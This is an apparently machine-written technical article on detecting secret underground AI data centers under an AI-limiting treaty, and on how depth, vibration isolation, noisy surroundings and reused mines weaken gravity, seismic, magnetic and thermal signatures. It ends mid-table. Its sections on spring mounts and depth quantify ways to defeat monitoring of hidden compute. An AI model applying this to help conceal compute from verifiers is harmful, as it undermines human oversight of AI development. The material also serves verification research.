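# Hiding Data Centers Underground: How Depth, Vibration Isolation, Industrial Noise and Existing Mines Weaken Geophysical Detection

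## What a buried data center is and what sensors can pick up from it

An underground data center is a computing facility whose servers, cooling plant and electrical equipment are housed in a mine, a bunker or a specially dug cavern. A few companies run such sites openly, including Lefdal in a former Norwegian mine and Pionen in a Stockholm bunker. A government could also run one in secret. If it had signed an agreement that limited AI development and required it to declare its large computing sites, the other parties would have to detect the secret one through rock. They could use several instruments from geophysics, the measurement of the ground's physical properties. How well these work depends on the site's depth, how well its machinery is isolated to reduce vibration, how much noise nearby industry makes, and whether the cavity already existed.

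Most proposals for such agreements work through hardware, because training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and chips can be counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the verifier, the state or international body checking compliance, three jobs: watch the chips in declared sites, keep new chips from going anywhere else, and find the chips already outside the system. If the last job fails, the verifier is monitoring only what the parties chose to show. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million have a known owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unaccounted for after further tracing. That would limit the largest hidden cluster to roughly a million chips.

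A concealer, meaning a state or organisation running a data center that it was obliged to declare and did not, has reason to build underground because large data centers stand out from above. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chiller plants but may need only 2,000 square metres of floor space, and in the United States just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. One satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample. Rock overhead hides the building from satellites. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that underground or industrially disguised sites are more likely to be used for evasion than the seabed.

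A data center may also be buried for an innocent reason, to protect it from attack. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, traced the spread of buried military sites to the Gulf War, which had shown that precision weapons could destroy almost anything above ground (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999, *Characterization of Underground Facilities*). Data centers now face the same threat. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Hall (2026) also reports attacks in Russia and Ukraine in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*. By September the Emirates were considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients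 to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Few companies have built data centers underground so far. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), the owner of a Kansas bunker business says that building underground costs about twice as much as building above ground and takes more than three years. A verifier who finds a buried data center has therefore found something unusual and expensive, but not necessarily a violation.

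### The parts that produce signatures

A signature is any physical effect of a site that an instrument could measure. The chips have no moving parts and mostly give off heat. One hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 MW, and Teague and colleagues put the total at about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches included. Practically all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the site.

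Removing the heat takes machinery. Fans push air through the racks, pumps circulate water, and compressors run the chillers. These machines rotate at nearly constant speed, so each produces tones, which are vibrations or sounds concentrated at one steady frequency. A common type of motor on a 50 Hz grid turns just under 25 times a second and shakes its foundation at that rate. Transformers hum at twice the grid frequency. The power feed carries a large alternating current, which produces a correspondingly strong magnetic field. Happer and colleagues heard of airborne sensors that could pick up power lines as much as 100 metres below ground. Warm air or water leaves through a portal, which is a tunnel entrance, shaft or duct that opens at the surface.

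The void, the underground space itself, is a signature even with every machine switched off, because the missing rock slightly lowers gravity above it. Large training runs also need people on site. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, by a count Teague and colleagues quote, and a technician has to fix common faults such as a bad network link by hand. Technicians and spare parts also enter through the portals.

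### The instruments

A gravimeter measures the local pull of gravity. Happer and colleagues put the resolution of a good stationary instrument at about 0.01 milligal, a hundred-millionth of normal gravity, compared with 1 milligal for one in an aircraft or a car. Gradiometers measure how gravity changes over a short distance. They work better than gravimeters in a moving vehicle because the vehicle's accelerations largely cancel out.

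Passive seismic sensing records the vibration that machines send into the ground. The usual sensor is the geophone, a simple and very sensitive device, and at least three are needed to locate a source. Happer and colleagues expect the useful frequencies to be between 10 and 250 Hz. At 250 Hz, a sensor has to be within about 200 to 600 metres of the machine in rock, or 20 to 60 metres in soil.

In an active seismic survey, the verifier sends vibrations into the ground with small explosions or a shaking machine and studies what reflects off the cavity. This can show the cavity's depth and shape, even if the site is silent. The wavelength limits the detail to about 20 metres in hard rock, even at 250 Hz. The survey is also hard to do without the concealer noticing.

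Motors, transformers and cables leak alternating magnetic fields, which a sensitive coil can measure. Rock hardly weakens these fields at such low frequencies, but they fade quickly with distance. The field of a compact source falls with the cube of distance, so it is a thousand times weaker ten times farther away. Natural magnetic noise, much of it from distant lightning, limits detection more than the coil's own sensitivity does.

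Active electromagnetic methods transmit a low-frequency field and look for places where the ground conducts differently. Their reach depends on the skin depth, the distance over which the field drops to about 37% of its strength:

δ ≈ 500 × √(ρ / f) metres

Here ρ is the resistivity of the ground in ohm-metres and f is the frequency in hertz. For rock of 1,000 ohm-metres, the formula gives about 160 metres at 10 kHz. A rule of thumb in oil and mineral exploration is that a cavity can be detected from about three times its diameter away. A contractor told Happer and colleagues about locating a mine tunnel 2.5 metres wide under 25 metres of Alaskan rock, ten times its width, but the rock was uniform and the contractor knew the tunnel was there.

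Ground-penetrating radar sends pulses into the ground at far higher frequencies, typically tens to hundreds of megahertz, and times the echoes. It gives a sharper picture but only to much shallower depths, at best some tens of metres in dry, resistive rock and often under a few metres in wet clay.

Thermal sensing measures surface temperature with infrared cameras, from the air or orbit. Rock conducts heat slowly, so the more likely targets are warm exhaust and discharged water. Happer and colleagues also proposed watching for heat shimmer above a vent, which an observer on the ground could see from several kilometres away with a small telescope.

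### The detection condition

All these methods obey the same bookkeeping. A signature starts with some strength, loses part of it on the way, and arrives at a sensor where other things are going on. What decides the matter is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signature compared with the background at the sensor. In decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 20 dB is a tenfold change in amplitude and a hundredfold change in power, the condition is a subtraction:

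S − L − N ≥ D

S is the source strength, L is the losses on the way to the sensor, N is the background at the sensor (including the sensor's own noise), and D is the margin the verifier wants to avoid false alarms.

For vibration, Happer and colleagues give an approximate formula for how fast the ground moves at the sensor:

A ≈ 2.5 µm/s × (100 m / R) × √(εP / 1 W) × e^(−αR/c)

P is the machine's acoustic power, ε the fraction of it that gets into the ground, R the distance, c the wave speed, and α an absorption term that grows with frequency. The first bracket describes spreading and the exponential describes absorption; together they make up L.

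Suppose a machine puts one milliwatt of vibration at 50 Hz into rock with fairly low absorption for near-surface rock. At a geophone a kilometre away, the ground moves at about 3 nanometres per second, or −51 dB relative to one micrometre per second. Happer and colleagues put natural and man-made background noise between −80 and −40 dB in each hertz of bandwidth, depending on the place, and the geophone's own noise at −50 dB. The machine's signal is therefore about level with the instrument noise at a quiet location and about 11 dB below the background at a noisy one.

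A data center runs day and night, so a verifier can average its signal over time. For a steady tone, averaging over 100 seconds narrows the effective bandwidth to 0.01 Hz and lowers the noise by 20 dB. The machine's signal is then 19 dB above the noise at the quiet location and about 9 dB above it at the noisy one, provided its frequency doesn't drift. The milliwatt is only an illustration. Happer and colleagues did not study how machines couple to the ground, and ε is probably the least certain number in the formula.

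The same condition applies to gravity, where the source is the missing mass and the signal weakens only with distance. Much of the background comes from uneven geology, and averaging for longer doesn't reduce that part because it doesn't change over time.

### Searching and confirming

A range of 1 km is useful if the verifier already suspects a particular hillside, but it is too short to search a whole country. One geophone with that range covers about 3 square kilometres, so mainland Norway would need some 100,000 of them to cover each point once, and at least three times as many to locate anything. Happer and colleagues give an even shorter range, about 100 metres, for gravity gradiometers and seismic imaging. The aircraft and satellite methods they compared mostly observe the surface.

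The best long-running test of tunnel hunting bears this out. From 1974 to 1990 hundreds of South Korean and American personnel looked for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarised zone, with drilling rigs, seismic sensors and electromagnetic sounding. They found four. Defectors' accounts suggested that about a dozen had been complete by the 1970s. The finds came mainly from those defectors, from North Korean mistakes and from luck, and the geophysics served mostly to pin down a tunnel that somebody had already reported. (A tunnel is a much smaller target than a data center, and an infiltration route has no 100 MW power supply.)

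Koopmanschap and Barten make the same distinction for AI agreements, calling geophysical sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", so the search has to start from other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and open sources such as news reports, for use alongside inspections of suspect sites. Geophones pose little threat to a site that nobody suspects, so weakening its geophysical signature helps a concealer only once a verifier has come close enough to set some up.

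### An example site, in megawatts and in chips

The worked examples use a hypothetical data center that draws 100 MW and fills a void of 100,000 cubic metres, such as a hall 20 metres wide, 10 metres high and 500 metres long. Excavating that void in ordinary hard rock would remove about 270,000 tonnes of mass. The volume is plausible for 100 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 2,000 square metres for 10 MW, which scales to 20,000 square metres for 100 MW, and a five-metre ceiling would give the same volume.

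How much computing 100 MW can support depends on how new the chips are. Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 actual H100s need about 130 MW. Newer hardware provides much more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *CoreWeave Norway* that an operating site in southern Norway runs 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW. In *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, it projects that a second site, in the north of the country, will run 265,000 on 92 MW by the end of 2026, although nothing there was running yet at the August update.

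| Hardware | H100-equivalents per MW | Computing on 100 MW | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 770 | 77,000 | 130 MW |
| CoreWeave Norway, operating | 1,210 | 121,000 | 82 MW |
| Microsoft Narvik, projected | 2,880 | 288,000 | 35 MW |

These figures are for the power supplied to the computing equipment. A site drawing 100 MW in total would have somewhat less for its chips, because cooling uses some of the power.

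The last column is the most worrying for a verifier. Computing that took 130 MW with H100s would take 35 MW with the hardware projected for Narvik, and at the example site's proportions the void would shrink from 130,000 cubic metres to 35,000. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, which halves the power needed for a given amount of computing roughly every eighteen months. They also cite a gain of about threefold a year from better training methods. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. A concealer could also split the work across several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider twenty sites, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 MW, and expect that a state could train across them at a tolerable penalty.

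Smaller sites produce weaker signatures, but the signatures don't all weaken at the same rate. The gravity effect is proportional to the volume of the void, and the heat is proportional to the power. Vibration falls more slowly because its amplitude scales with the square root of power, so a site with a tenth of the machinery shakes the ground about a third as hard. The example site is large by the standards of late 2026, so a verifier who cannot find it has little chance of finding smaller ones.

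A concealer can act on every term of the detection condition. Building deeper raises the losses by putting more overburden (the rock and soil above the void) between the machines and the sensor. Vibration isolation, which means mounting machines on springs or similar supports, lowers the source strength. Building among noisy industry raises the background, which is known as masking. Reusing a mine or a bunker mostly affects how the verifier interprets the evidence, since the void is already mapped. It also avoids most of the digging, which matters because Happer and colleagues expected tunnel-boring machines to produce the largest vibration signal.

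## How depth weakens gravity, seismic, magnetic and thermal signals

A site's signatures all weaken with depth, but at very different rates. Moving the example site from 100 metres to 500 metres deep would cut its gravity signal by as much as 96% and the low hum of its pumps by about 80%. At either depth, heat conducted through the rock would not reach the surface within the lifetime of any agreement.

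### Gravity

Directly above a compact void, gravity drops by

Δg = G × Δρ × V / d²

where G is the gravitational constant, Δρ the difference in density between the rock and the air that replaced it, V the volume, and d the depth to the middle of the void. In rock of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, the example site gives about 180 microgal at 100 metres, 20 at 300 metres and 7 at 500 metres. A microgal is a thousandth of a milligal, or roughly a billionth of normal gravity.

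The formula treats the missing mass as a single point. In a hall 500 metres long, much of that mass is far to either side of a gravimeter 100 metres above the middle. Spreading the mass along the hall in the calculation lowers the three figures to about 67, 15 and 6 microgal. The reduction is large at 100 metres but almost disappears by 500.

A good gravimeter can register differences this small, but a field survey is less accurate than its instruments. In October 2023 a team in Singapore carried two spring gravimeters over 24 square kilometres of forested island for a week, and brought them back each evening to a quantum gravimeter for calibration. *Field-Deployable Hybrid Gravimetry* (Shettell, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a combined error of about 27 microgal along the best-measured path. Most of that error came from uncertainty about height. A height error of 10 centimetres changes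 the corrected reading by about 24 microgal, so an error of 3 centimetres changes it by as much as the whole signal of the example site at 500 metres. Under the trees, satellite positioning fixed the height to within 10 centimetres at only 59 of the 262 stations.

Geology is the bigger problem. After all the corrections, gravity still varied by about 5 milligal across the island survey, 250 times the example site's signal at 300 metres. Much of this was a steady gradient, which an analyst can subtract, but smaller irregularities are harder to remove. At the soil density Shettell and colleagues used, a broad patch where soil replaces one extra metre of hard rock lowers gravity by about 46 microgal. Deeper voids also produce wider dips, with a width at half strength of about one and a half times the void's depth. At 300 metres, the verifier would be looking for a 20-microgal dip about 460 metres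 across, which a shallow hollow full of sediment can also produce.

A verifier who had surveyed the same ground before the digging could subtract the effect of the geology, which doesn't change. Measuring at the same fixed marks would also cancel most of the height error. On the Singapore error budget, the difference between the two surveys would be accurate to about 15 microgal, before allowing for changes in groundwater. That is enough to find the void at 100 metres, marginal at 300 and not enough at 500. A mine that already existed at the first survey would not show up as a change.

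Since the 1990s, gravimeters have improved mainly in stability. A quantum gravimeter drops a cloud of very cold atoms and measures their fall with laser pulses, so it has no spring to stretch with age. *Ultracold Quantum Gravimeters* (2026) cites a transportable instrument that held steady to 1 microgal over a month. Results are far worse in a moving vehicle. Everitt, White and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying*, report a stability of 0.67 milligal aboard a ship and a repeatability of about 6.3 milligal in a road trial at 100 km/h. Happer and colleagues put moving gravimeters at about 1 milligal in 1999. The example site at 100 metres would produce at most 0.18 milligal, less than any of these moving-instrument figures, so measurements taken while driving or flying past a hillside still cannot replace stationary ones.

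Gradiometers are less affected by movement than gravimeters, but their signal falls faster with depth. The vertical gradient above a compact void is 2GΔρV/d³. For the example site, this is about 36 eötvös at 100 metres, 1.3 at 300 and 0.3 at 500. (One eötvös is a change of 0.1 microgal per metre.) Happer and colleagues quoted detection limits of 0.5 to 1 eötvös for ship and airborne instruments, and calculated that an aircraft 100 metres up could detect a tunnel 10 metres wide at a depth of 45 metres.

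Field results are more modest. In May 2025 a Chinese team parked a minivan carrying a quantum gradiometer at points along a 16-metre line in a small wood in Wuhan. A conventional gravimeter had found a single dip of about 150 microgal along the line. The gradiometer showed two separate structures, which turned out to be a basement room and a water reservoir. *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used the data to estimate the water depth at 1.81 metres, and a direct measurement gave 1.85 metres.

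That is an impressive result for a target whose roof lay about half a metre below ground, and the team surveyed the site because they had seen an underground entrance. Surveys on successive days differed by 15 eötvös on average. At 100 metres, the example site's signal would exceed that if its void were compact, but the long hall would produce only about 8 eötvös. A light breeze rocked the van enough to interrupt measurements, and levelling took up to five minutes at some points. *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a US Air War College paper by Sepp from 2000, proposed flying a gradiometer on a small drone with a four-pound payload, but the sensor head in Wuhan weighed 66 kilograms and had to be stationary during measurements.

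### Vibration

For seismic waves, the formula in the previous section becomes more useful with the absorption written out:

A ∝ (1/r) × e^(−πfr / Qv)

Here r is the distance, f the frequency, v the wave speed and Q the rock's quality factor, which is higher in rock that absorbs less. With Q = 100 and v = 3,000 metres per second, 500 metres of rock absorb about 15% of the amplitude at 30 Hz and about 80% at 300 Hz. Spreading weakens both frequencies equally, by a factor of five between 100 and 500 metres. The low-frequency vibration of large fans and pumps therefore weakens mostly through spreading and very little through absorption.

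A Q of 100 may be too high for rock near the surface. Happer and colleagues assumed 10 to 30, which they considered typical there, and at those values the loss at 30 Hz rises to between 40% and 80%. An earlier JASON report, *Tunnel Detection* (Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain, 1980), gives an attenuation of 0.13 dB per metre for waves 3 metres long in granite, which works out to a Q of about 70. The figures are compatible because weathering lowers the Q of the upper rock by cracking it and filling the cracks with clay. If the wave speed is the same, 50 metres of weathered rock with a Q of 10 absorb as much of the signal as 500 metres of intact rock below with a Q of 100.

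By this formula, a wave loses 96% of its amplitude to absorption after travelling Q wavelengths. The earlier range of 200 to 600 metres in rock at 250 Hz comes from this rule, which gives 2 to 6 kilometres at 25 Hz. Depth removes the high frequencies that would help a verifier locate a machine precisely, but leaves the low ones that show something is running. At 25 Hz a wave in hard rock is about 200 metres long, so locating a pump within its hall is difficult even with a clear signal.

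The milliwatt source from the previous section shows that 500 metres of rock gives little protection. At a distance of one kilometre, it moved the ground at 3 nanometres per second. A geophone 500 metres directly above it would record about 10 nanometres per second, or 11 dB more. After 100 seconds of averaging at a quiet location, the tone would be 30 dB above the noise. If geophones can't detect a deep site, it is more likely because little vibration entered the rock than because of the depth.

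The sensors still have to touch the ground. A laser vibrometer measures vibration from a distance by reflecting a beam off a surface, but Happer and colleagues found it 30 dB noisier than a geophone in the best conditions and 50 to 60 dB noisier in turbulent daytime air. It detected a tunnel-boring machine 50 metres down, but that machine ran at a megawatt. Placing a special pair of reflectors on the ground reduced the extra noise to 15 dB over 200 metres, though they remark that a geophone with a simple data link might then work better.

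Fibre-optic sensing is the main change in seismic hardware since then. An instrument at one end of an optical cable sends laser pulses down the glass and measures tiny changes in the light that scatters back. Each stretch of a few metres acts as a separate vibration sensor, along tens of kilometres of cable. A single stretch is usually noisier than a good geophone, but the cable covers much more ground. The technique can also use telecom cables already in the ground, if one runs close enough to the site.

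Depth weakens the signal more in active seismic surveys because the wave has to travel down and back. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried one in 2012 over the site of Salut, a 1985 nuclear test in Nevada. The explosion had left a cavity about 600 metres down and, above it, a chimney of broken rock about 120 metres wide, with its top some 220 to 240 metres below the surface. Five people spent a week laying out geophones and driving a vibrating truck along the lines. *Application of Active Seismic and Electrical Methods* (Sweeney and Mellors, 2014) reports that surface waves slowed down over the chimney and showed a disturbed zone about 150 metres wide, precisely enough to guide drilling, but that the reflections were too ambiguous to identify anything.

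This is only partly encouraging for a verifier. The chimney had roughly forty times the volume of the example site, and the analysts knew where it was and fixed its base in their model in advance. But safety rules kept the truck about 250 metres from the spot above the explosion, and Nevada's layered volcanic rock absorbs seismic waves strongly. A bigger source in less absorbent rock would probably have given better results.

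### Magnetic and electric fields

Seen from far enough away, a motor or a loop of cable is a magnetic dipole, and its field is about

B ≈ 10⁻⁷ × m / r³ tesla

where m is the current multiplied by the area of the loop. Suppose the example site's equipment adds up to 1,000 ampere-square-metres. The field would be 100 picotesla at 100 metres, 3.7 at 300 and 0.8 at 500. Happer and colleagues describe an airborne sensor with a noise of 0.05 picotesla in one hertz of bandwidth. With 100 seconds of averaging, a sensor that good could in principle register the source from more than 2 kilometres away.

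The practical range is shorter because power lines throughout the region interfere with a mains-frequency signal. Happer and colleagues suggested measuring the vertical component of the field to reduce natural noise, which is mostly horizontal. The source strength of 1,000 is an assumption. In 1999, Happer and colleagues called source strength the central unknown and recommended measuring the fields around ordinary commercial machinery.

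At 50 Hz, the skin depth in rock of 1,000 ohm-metres is about 2.2 kilometres, so about 80% of the field passes through 500 metres of it. In shale of 10 ohm-metres, the skin depth is about 220 metres, and only about 11% of the field passes through the same thickness. Soft, wet rock therefore hides this one signature better than granite does.

Steel also disturbs the Earth's steady magnetic field. In *Experimental Demonstration of Underground Structure Characterization Using Sensitive Magnetic Sensors*, Ganguly (1999) reported detecting a steel rod six feet long and an inch thick from 70 feet (21 metres), and expected to detect tunnel linings from 100 metres or more. The effect falls with the cube of distance, so producing the same signal from 500 metres away would take about 95 tonnes of steel. A 100 MW data center probably contains more than that. Happer and colleagues nevertheless called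 this approach "especially unpromising", because magnetic minerals in the ground produce similar disturbances. Ganguly worked for a company that made the sensors, and detecting a rod at 21 metres is weak evidence that they could distinguish a tunnel lining from the surrounding geology.

Signals from active electromagnetic surveys fade at much shallower depths. The exploration industry's three-diameter rule implies that a hall 20 metres wide would be detectable from about 60 metres away. One contractor tried to find the 5-metre tunnel of the abandoned Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which lies 55 to 60 metres down. A 1995 run placed the tunnel at nearly the right depth, but the results of a later run were less encouraging. Lower frequencies reach deeper but show less detail. At Salut, one electrical method reached only about 150 metres. Another resolved the rock layers down to 700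 metres, but the steel casing of the old borehole swamped the data and the cavity did not show up.

Metal can make underground structures easier to detect as well as harder. In 1993 the US Army compared six detection techniques on a smuggling tunnel under the Mexican border at Otay Mesa, California. Mack, Moses and colleagues, in *Detection of Underground Structures and Tunnels*, say the Army judged that the best all-purpose method was to induce currents in a tunnel's wiring and other conductors and detect the resulting field. One of their co-authors worked for the firm that had developed this method. Still, the principle suits a data center, which is full of cable. Mack and colleagues estimated that frequencies of 5 to 100 kHz could carry a usable signal through the ground, and that off-the-shelf amplifiers could raise the transmitter's power a millionfold.

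### Radar and heat

Ground-penetrating radar loses signal quickly with depth. Vesecky and colleagues cite tests on granite from the Korean border that showed losses of 0.1 to 1 dB per metre at around 30 MHz, depending mostly on how wet the rock was. A radar of the time could tolerate a total loss of about 100 dB, which in wet granite allows a round trip of about 100 metres, or a depth of 50 metres. The round trip to a site 500 metres deep in the same rock would lose 1,000 dB, and better electronics cannot make up the difference. Radar reaches even less far in soil, where Sepp gives a limit of about 15 feet in sand under the best conditions.

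Satellite radar avoids this problem by measuring how far the surface sinks. A tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13 metres deep in English clay lowered the ground above it by 2.2 centimetres in 23 days and by 8 centimetres within 504 days. An analyst can measure movements of that size by comparing radar images from before and after the digging. Happer and colleagues expected the effect for tunnels in soil, within a few tens of metres of the surface. A cavern deep in strong rock supports itself and would lower the surface much less.

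Conducted heat is the slowest signal of all. The time it takes to cross a thickness d of rock is roughly

t ≈ d² / κ

where κ is the thermal diffusivity, about a millionth of a square metre per second in typical hard rock. That gives 3 years for 10 metres, about 300 years for 100 metres and nearly 8,000 for 500. The warming would be faint even then. If the hall's walls were 20 degrees warmer than the ground surface, about 0.6 watts would flow through each square metre of a 100-metre roof, while the midday sun delivers about 1,000. So practically all of the 100 MW has to leave by air or water.

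Very shallow tunnels can leave visible signs at the surface. In November 1974 a South Korean patrol noticed a line of odd vegetation and later saw steam rising from the ground. The tunnel underneath, the first found along the border, was only half a metre down.

| Signature of the example site | 100 m | 300 m | 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity, compact void | 180 µGal | 20 µGal | 7 µGal |
| Gravity, hall 500 m long | 67 µGal | 15 µGal | 6 µGal |
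| Gravity gradient, compact void | 36 eötvös | 1.3 eötvös | 0.3 eötvös |
| Vibration at 30 Hz, compared with 100 m | 100% | 31% | 18% |
| Vibration at 300 Hz, compared with 100 m | 100% | 18% | 6% |
| Magnetic field of an assumed 1,000 A·m² source, ignoring absorption | 100 pT | 3.7 pT | 0.8 pT |
| Time for heat to conduct to the surface | 300 years | 2,900 years | 7,900 years |

Happer and colleagues ranked the methods in much the same order. They rated vibration sensing "promising", gravity gradiometers and passive magnetic sensing "uncertain", and electromagnetic induction "not promising". They concluded that underground structures are very hard to find below about 30 metres, even with years of access on the ground. They mainly recommended developing small sensors that could sit close to a suspected site. Their study dealt mostly with identifying the purpose of a known facility, which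 is easier than finding one.

The quantum instruments of 2025 and 2026 would change the gravity rating less than their sensitivity suggests. They remove instrument drift, but the larger obstacles at these depths are height errors and uneven geology, which remain with any instrument.

### Depth under a mountain

The depths in the table assume flat ground. Under a mountain, the rock above a hall can be much thicker than the rock beside it. Sepp cites a Cold War recommendation of 2,000 feet of cover against nuclear attack, and stresses that this meant the shortest distance to any point on the surface, including the mountain's sides. Detection also depends on the shortest distance to the surface. A site with 500 metres of rock overhead may be much closer than that to a public road in the next valley.

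If a hall lies 500 metres below a summit and 200 metres from a valley side, a sensor on the valley side receives vibration at least two and a half times as strong as a sensor on the summit does, and a magnetic field about sixteen times as strong. The gravity signal also depends on the sensor's height relative to the hall, because an ordinary gravimeter measures only the vertical pull. An instrument level with the void would barely detect the missing mass. If it were 100 metres higher up the slope, and still 200 metres from the void, the signal would be about 22 microgal, three times what it is at the summit. Steep terrain also affects gravity, and a survey on a mountainside would have to account for this. Shettell and colleagues could leave the terrain effect out on their low-lying island with an error of about 1 microgal.

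A verifier may know where the portal is but not where the hall is. In Sepp's example, an access tunnel 8,000 feet long could lead to a hall anywhere within about 19 square kilometres. That area is too large to survey with gravity measurements a few metres apart, but about ten geophones with a range of a kilometre would cover it once, and about thirty could locate a source.

### Boreholes and neighbouring tunnels

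If distance causes most of the signal loss, the obvious response is to put the sensor underground too, as Vesecky and colleagues recommended for the Korean border in 1980. A borehole shortens the signal's path and puts the sensor below the weathered layer, which scatters and absorbs waves more than the rock beneath it. The depth of that layer varies by place, and they cite four sites in Australian granite where weathering reached 37, 45, 70 and 274 metres.

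The preferred arrangement used two holes, with a transmitter in one and a receiver in the other. A tunnel between the holes weakens the signal, so the crew moves the instruments up and down and records where the signal dips. Seismic waves were preferred to radio waves because, at the same wavelength, granite absorbs them only about a tenth as fast. But they can cause false alarms, because a clay-filled crack a few centimetres wide can reflect up to 90% of a seismic wave's power, and weathered granite has many such cracks. A large hall should be easier to tell apart from a crack than a two-metre tunnel is, but none of these studies tested a large hall.

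Drilling can also show directly whether a cavity exists. The second Korean tunnel ran through granite 50 to 100 metres down. Explosions and ground tremors raised suspicion in November 1973, and seismic listening narrowed the location. The South Koreans then planned 69 boreholes, each 100 metres deep, about three metres apart along a 225-metre strip. They had finished 44 by the time one broke into the tunnel and 6,000 litres of drilling fluid drained away. That tunnel was only 2.2 metres wide, and a dozen holes along the same strip would be enough to find a hall 20 metres wide. However, each hole would have to go deeper, and the host state would have to allow the drilling.

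Existing tunnels could offer the same proximity without new drilling. Many mountains that could hide a cavern already contain railways, roads, hydropower galleries or old mine workings. Some of these places may be quiet enough for sensitive instruments. Physicists would like to install an atom interferometer 800 metres tall in a shaft at Sedrun, Switzerland, which leads to the Gotthard Base Tunnel, one of the world's longest railway tunnels. *Environmental Measurements in the Sedrun Access Shaft to the Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2026) concludes that vibration and electromagnetic noise at the top and bottom of the shaft could both meet the experiment's requirements.

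A tunnel 100 metres from a suspected hall would help a verifier more than any recent advance in sensors. Moving a sensor from 500 metres away to 100 multiplies the magnetic field it measures by 125 and the 30 Hz vibration by nearly six. The tunnel also puts the sensor below most of the wind and traffic noise at the surface. The gain in gravity signal depends on the tunnel's position, because a gravimeter level with the hall would miss most of the effect that one in a gallery directly above it would measure.

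## Keeping machine vibration out of the rock

Vibration isolation hides a machine from geophones better than hundreds of metres of extra rock. Steel springs like those under the pumps of many office buildings can keep more than 90% of a machine's vibrating force out of the floor. In the earlier example, a geophone 500 metres above a one-milliwatt source recorded its tone 30 dB above the noise after 100 seconds. Springs that stop 96% of the force would reduce that margin to about 2 dB. Reducing the vibration much further is difficult, because it also leaves the machine through pipes, cables and the surrounding air.

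### Where the tones come from

No rotor is perfectly balanced. The heavier side pulls on the bearings once per turn, so the lowest tone of most machines is at the shaft speed. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Noise and Vibration Control* (2022), a design manual for military buildings, gives the example of a pump that turns 1,800 times a minute and so shakes at 30 Hz. Blades add a higher tone because each one pushes a pulse of air or water as it passes a fixed point. This blade-passing frequency is the shaft speed multiplied by the number of blades. With ten blades, the same pump also produces a tone at 300 Hz.

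A gearbox can spread one machine's tones across a wide range of frequencies. Some of the cooling-tower fans at a research reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, have motors that turn 30 times a second, while the fans turn at most 2.7 times a second. The fans' main tone is at about 21.4 Hz, which is what eight blades would produce at that speed.

Transformers have no rotating parts, but they hum because their steel cores change length very slightly when magnetised. The change is the same whichever way the field points, so the core stretches twice in every cycle of the current. The hum is therefore at 100 Hz on a 50 Hz grid and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, with weaker tones at multiples of that frequency. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, a transformer can become about 10 dB noisier when its core plates or bolts come loose, and manufacturers sell models 15 to 20 dB quieter than normal. Two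 transformers of the same rating can therefore differ by 25 dB or more.

### What springs do

To work out the effect of springs, treat the machine as a mass m that moves only up and down on a spring of stiffness k, above a floor that doesn't move at all. The rotor pushes on the machine with a force of strength F₀ and frequency f. The machine's displacement x then obeys

m × x″ + k × x = F₀ × sin(2πft)

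where x″ is its acceleration. The solution is a vibration at the same frequency with an amplitude of F₀ / (k − 4π²f²m). The floor receives only the force in the spring, k × x. Dividing that by F₀ gives the transmissibility, the fraction of the force that reaches the floor:

T = 1 / |1 − (f / fₙ)²|, with fₙ = √(k / m) / 2π

Here fₙ is the natural frequency, the rate at which the machine would bounce if pushed down and released. A motor shaking at 25 Hz on 5 Hz mounts has a frequency ratio of 5, so T is 1/24. About 4% of the force gets through, a 28 dB reduction, and the vibration power entering the rock falls almost 600-fold. The spring works because the machine is too heavy to move far before the force reverses, so it barely compresses the spring.

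Softer springs isolate better but sag more under the machine's weight. A 5 Hz mount sags by about 1 centimetre and a 1 Hz mount by about 25 centimetres. The Corps manual's predecessor, *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090*, gives a range of about 1 to 6 Hz for steel springs. In theory, a 1 Hz mount would reduce the force from the 25 Hz motor by 56 dB.

### Why real mounts do worse

Springs reduce the force reaching the floor only when the machine shakes at more than about 1.4 times the natural frequency. Below that they increase it, and near the natural frequency the machine can swing violently. A fan turning at 2.7 Hz on 5 Hz mounts would send about 40% more force into the floor than if it were bolted down. Faster machines also pass through the natural frequency whenever they start or stop, and for those few seconds they shake the floor harder than they would without springs.

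Engineers limit the swing with damping, which turns some of the motion into heat. A damper also connects the machine to the floor, however, and at high frequencies it passes more force than the spring does. With damping, the formula becomes

T = √[(1 + (2ζr)²) / ((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)]

where r is f / fₙ and ζ is the damping ratio, which is 0 with no damping and 1 when the machine settles without bouncing at all. For 5 Hz mounts it gives these values:

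| Frequency of the force | No damping | ζ = 0.02 | ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
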